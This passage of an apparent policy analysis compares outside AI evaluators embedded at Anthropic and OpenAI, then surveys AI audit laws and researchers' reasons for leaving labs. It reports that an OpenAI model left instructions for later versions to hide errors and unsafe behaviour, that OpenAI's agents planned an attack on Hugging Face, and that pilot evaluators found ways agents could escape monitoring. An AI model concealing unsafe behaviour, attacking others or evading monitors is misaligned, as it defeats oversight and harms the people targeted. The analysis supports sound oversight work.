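| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training records and models relevant to the four claims |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
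| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
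| Money and resources | METR relies on donations; Anthropic supplies office space and equipment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Power to stop a release | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |

METR can look at anything at Anthropic except what is on a short list, while Apollo can look only at what its agreement with OpenAI covers. The difference matters most for problems nobody has thought of yet. Before July 2026, no contract would have listed an improvised message board where OpenAI's agents planned an attack, so an evaluator with Apollo's terms might have had no right to see it.

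Apollo's four claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that models don't do so even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the third, because a lack of known attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. The claims address a real concern, since OpenAI had previously reported that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave instructions for later versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

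Records of internal use are particularly valuable because models may behave differently in tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which researchers ran it. In this respect, even Apollo's limited access is much better than what most visiting reviewers have had.

OpenAI's choice of interviewees could seriously handicap Apollo. Suppose 200 people work on the models and ten of them know about a problem. If Apollo interviewed ten people at random, it would have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If OpenAI offers the most senior people, or those who wrote the documentation, the chance could be much lower, even if no one means to hide anything. Apollo has the right to suggest names, but this helps mainly once it has a lead.

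Six people may also be too few. Discussing METR's work at Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that a team of this size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He added that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR can choose what to read, but it will have to leave a lot unread. Apollo is less exposed to this problem because it has only four claims to examine.

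### The narrower jobs

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by making scored attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The two had also provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled its scope.

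Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. This is a significant gap because a model can do damage before any customer has used it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring it closer to those decisions than any other published plan.

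Goodfire's researchers will watch models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence. But its researchers will help build models that another evaluator might later have to criticise.

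As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that job first. It is less technically interesting than searching for hidden motives in a model, but it might have prevented more harm in 2026. An evaluator with a checklist might have discovered that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests.

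### The complaint that OpenAI broke its promise

Mikita Balesni was one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. He says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, he and the other two, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said the terms were a retreat from Altman's pledge and made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to.

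Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine contrasts this with METR's view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and the three researchers have an obvious grievance, but anyone can check their main complaint against the announcements, which offer less access than an employee gets.

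OpenAI said it wrote its rules with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It also said that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized". The company presented the agreements as a first phase, to be followed by longer embedded work, according to ITPro. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

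The security argument has some merit, because assessors may also work with OpenAI's competitors. But Anthropic runs the same risk with METR, and manages it by normally withholding its models' architecture and separating the six evaluators from the rest of METR. It still encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI needs to choose whom Apollo interviews.

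Anthropic compares less favourably with OpenAI when other evaluators are included. OpenAI gave limited access to four organisations, while Anthropic gave extensive access only to METR, the one evaluator in its top tier. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Apollo has better publication rights than SecureBio.

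AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called the scope of METR's work at OpenAI extremely narrow but considered the four collaborations reasonable as a first step. That seems a fair judgement of the work, but OpenAI may still have broken its promise, since Altman hadn't said that employee-like access would come later.

### What each contract protects

METR's agreement with Anthropic strongly protects inside knowledge and the freedom to publish. It also requires loyalty to Anthropic, but only in keeping the company's secrets. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team has found.

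This separation makes it harder for evaluators to draw on their colleagues' expertise. Like the inspector at Davis-Besse, one of METR's six might find a strange record at Anthropic without knowing that a colleague had seen something similar at OpenAI. Colleagues outside the team would also struggle to notice if the six grew too friendly with their hosts, because they couldn't compare the team's conclusions with the evidence.

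OpenAI's contracts prioritize protecting the company's secrets. They use the assessors' technical skill well, because each assessor has a task that suits its speciality, but they do much less to provide the inside knowledge that comes from ordinary conversations with staff. Assessors can publish their conclusions, though OpenAI wrote in its November announcement that it may redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

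Tirole's theory of collusion supports short assignments like these, but an assessor on a short contract soon depends on the company for another. Transluce will deliver its first verdict on OpenAI's tests before the longer assessment that both organisations intend. Similarly, Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review. An evaluator that writes a harsh review could therefore lose the access it needs to write a better one. Each company could largely remove the pressure to be lenient by committing to the second stage before it sees the results of the first.

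### Faculty, Accenture and the question of money

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. Faculty is a commercial firm, so it presumably charges for this work.

Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products may matter more than the evaluation fee. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluation earned Accenture $2 million a year and the rest of its business with Anthropic earned $50 million. If a harsh report carried a 5% risk of losing that other business, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, more than the evaluation fee. A damning report would also make Claude harder for Accenture to sell. These incentives could affect Faculty's researchers even if they knew nothing about the sales figures, because Accenture's managers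 decide whom to promote and which contracts to pursue.

Since 2002, US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators similarly require that they not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it may not seriously depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic could make that case more easily if it published what it pays Faculty and how much other business the two companies do. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. If that applies to Faculty, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic would also have the least freedom to publish.

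Faculty could still be useful. A commercial firm can hire quickly and offer careers to people who would not join a nonprofit, and its tests may find real faults. But Anthropic shouldn't present those tests as independent oversight comparable to METR's.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't have to please a paying client. But donors can lose interest, and few evaluators are likely to raise as much as METR has.

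A common pool is the obvious alternative, because it worked in Gujarat as part of a package in which the companies also lost the right to choose their auditors. The companies could afford it. A pool of $100 million a year, split equally among the six that signed the White House accord, would cost each less than $17 million. Deciding who spends the money is the hard part. If the companies control it, evaluators will have to please six clients instead of one. Ho and Mallick's proposal to route part of an auditor's fee through a regulator avoids this problem, but it needs a regulator willing to do this.

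A funding pool would help Faculty more than METR, which depends on the companies mainly for access. METR would benefit more from a guaranteed right to return than from a guaranteed income.

Governments could pay evaluators directly, as the US Air Force pays the Aerospace Corporation. That arrangement works partly because the Air Force suffers if its rocket explodes. A government that mainly wants a fast-growing AI industry has less reason to fund a demanding evaluator. CNBC reported that President Donald Trump had recently praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". American evaluators who relied on federal money in 2026 might therefore have felt some pressure to be agreeable. A fixed budget over several years would reduce that pressure.

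### Weaknesses found and repaired

The best evidence that embedded evaluators change anything comes from two pilots before the September pledges. In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents. He had substantial access to internal systems, and staff answered his questions. METR (2026) reported that he found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic had repaired some of them. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and METR published more of the details in May.

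The OpenAI pilot ran from July 21 to August 11, starting about a week after the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers from METR and Redwood could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI employees, on laptops that never left the building. They found several ways in which agents could escape monitoring or get around security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

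OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so it might have found some of the weaknesses itself. Even so, two people took three weeks to find several serious weaknesses in a system that OpenAI's own specialists had built, which is good evidence that outsiders can add to a safety team's work.

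The pilots are much weaker evidence that outsiders can overcome resistance. Both companies had asked for the tests, and companies generally want to fix holes in their own security. Neither pilot required an executive to postpone a launch or take computing power from a product group. A case where an embedded evaluator recommended either step would be a far better test.

### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

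On November 5 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The project was separate from the work of the six people with desks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said it had begun well before the embedded programme, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR staff carried out the assessment between August 12 and October 29, with what METR called unprecedented access to internal data. As of November 5, METR had listed no publications under the embedded team's name.

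The report is still the best example of what long, deep access can reveal. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that figure very uncertain.

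Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but both figures could be roughly right. If half the time it takes to develop a model is spent waiting for training runs and experiments, making everything else 12 times faster would make the whole process only 1.85 times faster.

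An outsider with access only to public models would have struggled to see the change. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with a recent model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that the company had not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. METR also said that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Its evaluators were evidently getting important information from internal evidence, since it changed their minds.

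METR also contradicted its host, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic could not block that conclusion, but it cut down a report that originally ran to about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

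McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That is a better argument than trade secrecy alone, and it may well be correct, but only Anthropic and METR can tell whether it applies to every redaction. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gives readers some idea of what is missing.

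Anthropic may yet change its practice as a result. McCandlish promised an analysis of how the company measured up to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and new steps on safety and security. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. METR deserves little credit for that proposal, because Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR's researchers were still at work.

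Soon after the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own project, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. METR can argue this in public but has no power to decide it. McCandlish, who had also defended the redactions, is responsible for applying the policy.

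## What laws and accords let an outside overseer do

METR's rights at Anthropic come from a contract, which Anthropic could decline to renew. A law could give an evaluator rights that no company can withdraw. By December 2026 several governments had made rules about outside overseers of AI companies, but few of these rules require a company to give an overseer access, and fewer still require anyone to act on what the overseer finds.

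### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then checks the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

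That last duty is the most valuable part because it makes somebody responsible for acting on a finding. But its value depends on the directors, and at Meta, directors who forced a delay on Mark Zuckerberg could lose their seats because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. It has no penalties, supervising agency, named auditors or testing standards, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. A company therefore picks its own auditor, and the accord does not entitle that auditor to see particular records or publish its findings. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it carries no legal weight. In June Trump had also ordered a scheme for the government to examine models before release, which is also voluntary,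 according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to hold the first review by a board committee by January 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies may also hire auditors a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. Four weeks is little time to find a new auditor, so some companies will probably name one they already use.

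The accord made outside assessment politically respectable. Eastland reports that Trump's officials had distrusted the most experienced evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". That distrust could still push companies towards general audit firms, which attract less suspicion in Washington but may know much less about testing AI models.

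The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn their promises into law "over time", according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, but some states had already started doing so.

### Protected reporting in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law also lets the attorney general seek civil penalties and protects whistleblowers, according to a summary by the California Governor's Office (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Because the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the penalty for one violation can't exceed 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

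An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably necessary and send the results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped these requirements. Under the final law, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but could comply while hardly using any.

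SB 53 does more for insiders. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most of a safety team. A company may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

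Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. This gives directors a source of bad news that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill, and so partly breaks the circle Caputo described at OpenAI.

In a lawsuit, an employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Such a lawsuit could force OpenAI to reveal what it thinks Balesni, Korbak and Wang did wrong. But it is doubtful that the law covers their situation, because talking to METR is not on the list of protected disclosures, and they would have to connect their concern about less readable reasoning to a specific danger.

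These provisions do not protect embedded evaluators, because they are not company employees. The law protects employees who warn their superiors or the state, but does little for those who reveal too much when answering an outside evaluator's questions. A short amendment could also protect disclosures to evaluators the company has admitted, without exposing any secrets to the public.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go to the press. But most safety staff at the leading American companies work outside Europe, so few of them could rely on it.

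New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law closely follows SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not require outside audits and has no whistleblower rules, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

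### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California had repeatedly dropped compulsory audits, partly because nobody had decided who was qualified to do them. Business groups called the supply of AI auditors and standards "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Their objection had merit, but few firms would train auditors unless the law required AI companies to buy audits.

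On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and, from January 2029, bans unregistered auditors from checking whether a company's controls comply with state law. SB 813 creates a higher rank, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who have shown the state that they can assess the risks of AI systems. An executive order later that month moved some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

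The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets fairly strict rules on independence. Auditors may not check their own work or audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Goodfire, for example, could not audit a control that it had helped OpenAI build. People who held a relevant job at a company in the past 12 months may not work on its audit, and auditors may not seek a job there during an audit.

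An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. Lawmakers removed that ban, so an auditor can now apply for a job at the company right after giving it a favourable report. The evidence on Gujarat auditors and American bank examiners suggests that this may matter less than who chooses and pays the auditor. The laws change little there, since the company still chooses. A verification organisation can charge the company market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

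The audit report goes to the company, and neither law requires its publication. The report must state what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in access, which could keep a board from mistaking a narrow audit for a thorough one. Auditors must not stop their own staff from reporting a breach of the rules to the attorney general. That protection could have helped someone like Carmen Segarra at the New York Fed.

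Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it "voluntary". The main incentive to have an audit is that a court must treat it as relevant, but not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let approved bodies certify models and withdraw certificates, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Many companies would have wanted such a certificate, but it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier.

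The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for verification organisations, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the subject well, but they work for companies that the verifiers will later judge, so the agency will need enough expertise of its own to notice self-serving advice.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws because they would add California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

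### Rules that open the door

Illinois went further in spring 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that Governor JB Pritzker had indicated he would sign it.

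The company picks the auditor but must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains any material deviation. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can obtain the report, while the public gets a high-level summary. None of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for checking compliance.

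The auditor must also assess whether the company has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules. This can strengthen insiders' position. For example, a safety officer who had lost control of a budget or a reporting line could support a complaint with an audit report that recorded the loss.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

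Under the safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators chosen by the company normally test a new model. The company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and in good faith but found nobody suitable. Only a handful of organisations in the world are competent to do this testing, so a company might often be able to use the second exception honestly.

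The code's rules on publishing findings are stronger. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions of the model. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Ordinary contracts with evaluators seldom set a fixed limit on such delays.

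The EU's AI Office, which backs the code, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to source code. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. These powers let the office compel access, but they are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how willingly it will use them or whether its staff can keep up with the companies' own experts.

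### How a licensed verifier would work

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine compulsory audits with a licensing system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. A longer draft that the two representatives published in June and press accounts of the bill suggest that the system would work as follows.

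1. The Commerce Department licenses independent verification organisations and sets rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest.
2. A large developer publishes information about its models, writes a plan for managing severe risks and hires a licensed verifier, twice a year in the June draft.
3. The developer gives the verifier prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records.
4. The verifier judges whether the developer complies with the law and whether its plan, monitoring and response to known risks are adequate.
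5. The results go to the government, which can refer a case to the attorney general. The public sees periodic summaries that combine the findings of many audits.
6. The government can suspend or revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is poor.

The fourth step is the most ambitious. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The federal verifier would also judge whether the plan was good enough. That judgment requires far more expertise, and honest verifiers could disagree about it.

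In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Separate Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

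Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which presumably means that federal rules would replace them. If lawmakers weakened the bill's audits during negotiations, outside overseers could end up with less power than the Illinois law alone would have given them.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

In all these schemes except direct oversight by a regulator, the company picks the outsider. Suppose five licensed verifiers each have a 70% chance of rejecting a particular weak safety plan, independently of the others. A company assigned a verifier at random would get the plan approved 30% of the time. If it could quietly sound out all five and hire the most lenient, it would get approval 83% of the time. These figures are invented, but plants in Gujarat could shop for auditors this way under the old rules.

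People who sell audits share the worry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Established firms benefit from rules that keep out cheap competitors, but they may still be right, because a client who only wants a certificate has no reason to pay extra for a thorough search.

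Supporters of licensing reply that verifiers will compete on methods, not standards. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the model and sponsored California's SB 813, says the FRONTIER Act sets a single public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and holds both developers and verifiers to it. A verifier that approves weak plans risks its licence. Verifiers could compete by inventing better tests, which a law prescribing one method would discourage.

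The reply works only if the government catches lenient verifiers fairly often. If leniency earns a verifier an extra $3 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $20 million, honesty pays better only if leniency raises the yearly risk of revocation by more than 15 percentage points. Fathom wants the government to revoke licences when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could approve weak plans for many years before one occurred. The government would have to repeat a sample of the audits itself, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

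Revocation is also a less credible threat when there are few verifiers. If only three organisations could do the work, removing one might leave some developers without a legal way to comply, so officials would hesitate to do it. Letting the government assign verifiers would deal with verifier shopping more directly, but none of these laws provides for it.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a different partial remedy, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governments would fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money for them, and each evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were appropriate. A lenient evaluator would then have to defend its reasoning in public, which would constrain it more than a confidential report to the company or a summary of many audits.

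### Who could stop a release

| Rule | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider can demand to see | Who gets the findings | Who can make the company act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Nothing specific | A board committee | The board committee |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | Nothing specific | The company | Nobody under these two laws |
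| New York's RAISE Act | The state | Incident reports and required filings | The state | The attorney general, through the courts |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | All materials reasonably necessary | The company and state officials; the public gets a summary | State officials, if the company has broken the law |
| EU code of practice | The company | Enough access to test the model | The company; evaluators can publish after release | The AI Office, through the AI Act |
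| EU AI Office | The EU | Documents, the model and source code | The European Commission | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The company, from licensed verifiers | Unredacted documents, staff and records | The government; the public gets summaries | The commerce secretary and the attorney general |

No auditor or evaluator in the table can halt a release. They can only give evidence to somebody else who might.

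The European Commission has the clearest power of this kind already in force. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although the AI Act doesn't require approval before launch. Because the power concerns the European market, it would be much less useful against a model that a company was still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would cover internal work as well as launches. But the government would have to prove that a catastrophe was close, much as NASA's engineers had to prove danger. Fathom supports the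 bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a lower threshold, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments later removed the ban, and the remaining law is about plans and reports.

Dario Amodei wants something stronger than any of these. In a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes, he argued that the most powerful models should undergo mandatory outside testing and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail, as the FAA can with aircraft. An agency with this power can still rely too heavily on the company's own staff, as the 737 MAX showed. But a legal power to stop work can be effective even if the regulator never issues an order, as it was at Davis-Besse.

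California's strongest check so far is an agreement it negotiated with OpenAI on the company's Safety and Security Committee. The agreement does not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. Mondaq reports that Newsom's September order raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. An on-site verifier's authority would depend largely on whether it could trigger the switch itself or only ask an official to do so.

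## What researchers, staff and former staff say about staying or leaving

People who work on AI safety have to decide where they can do the most good. Some have left safety teams to join outside evaluators, others have moved in the opposite direction, and several have published their reasons. Their accounts include details that aren't in contracts or statutes, such as what colleagues admit in private. But most of these writers are also defending a choice they recently made.

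### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. Managers find exit hard to ignore, but they learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn more from voice, though protesting takes effort and they can disregard it. Managers are more likely to heed a protest if the protester might leave, but if exit is too easy, people leave without protesting.

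Loyalty to an organisation makes people slower to leave. It can also make them more effective at pressing for change from inside, because they have a reason to work for reform and managers take notice when one of them threatens to go. But many AI researchers are more loyal to a mission than to an employer, which can make them leave sooner.

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, leaving few people to complain. An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose each of five team members independently has a 30% chance of objecting to a bad safety decision. The chance that at least one objects is 83%, but if three of the five leave, it falls to 51%.

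A researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds, whereas a customer who stops using a bad railway escapes the bad service. Hirschman thought this could be a rational reason to stay. But he distrusted this reasoning, because the worse an organisation becomes, the more important it seems to have a sensible person inside, so people can use it to justify staying forever. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Some became the government's official doubters, whose objections everyone expected and discounted.

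### A resignation that current staff backed

In September 2026 exit and voice worked together, although Hirschman mostly treated them as alternatives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

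Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. This time, current employees publicly agreed, which made Coxon's concerns harder to dismiss as those of a disillusioned employee. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety lead, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

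Critics reply that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and get rules that favour them. Coxon had less to gain than most because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. However, he told Axios that he still had equity in OpenAI.

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published his promise to admit outside evaluators. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reported him as saying that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Other events may also have contributed to the promise. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's leaders had also issued warnings days before Coxon left. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes Coxon as the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people start to admit a view they already held once they see others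 doing so. If that is right, Coxon affected the timing of the promise more than its substance, and another event might have done the same.

Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what some staff believe about the industry's direction. Because he built models and did not check them, it reveals little about how safety teams fare and is very weak evidence on whether Anthropic's executives overrule its safety staff. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. He rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he only said in public what researchers say in private.

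### Reasons for leaving

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years, and founded the organisation that became METR. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and effective outside because she was "not very good at navigating political things". That reason is partly about temperament, so a more tactful person with the same opinions might have done better by staying.

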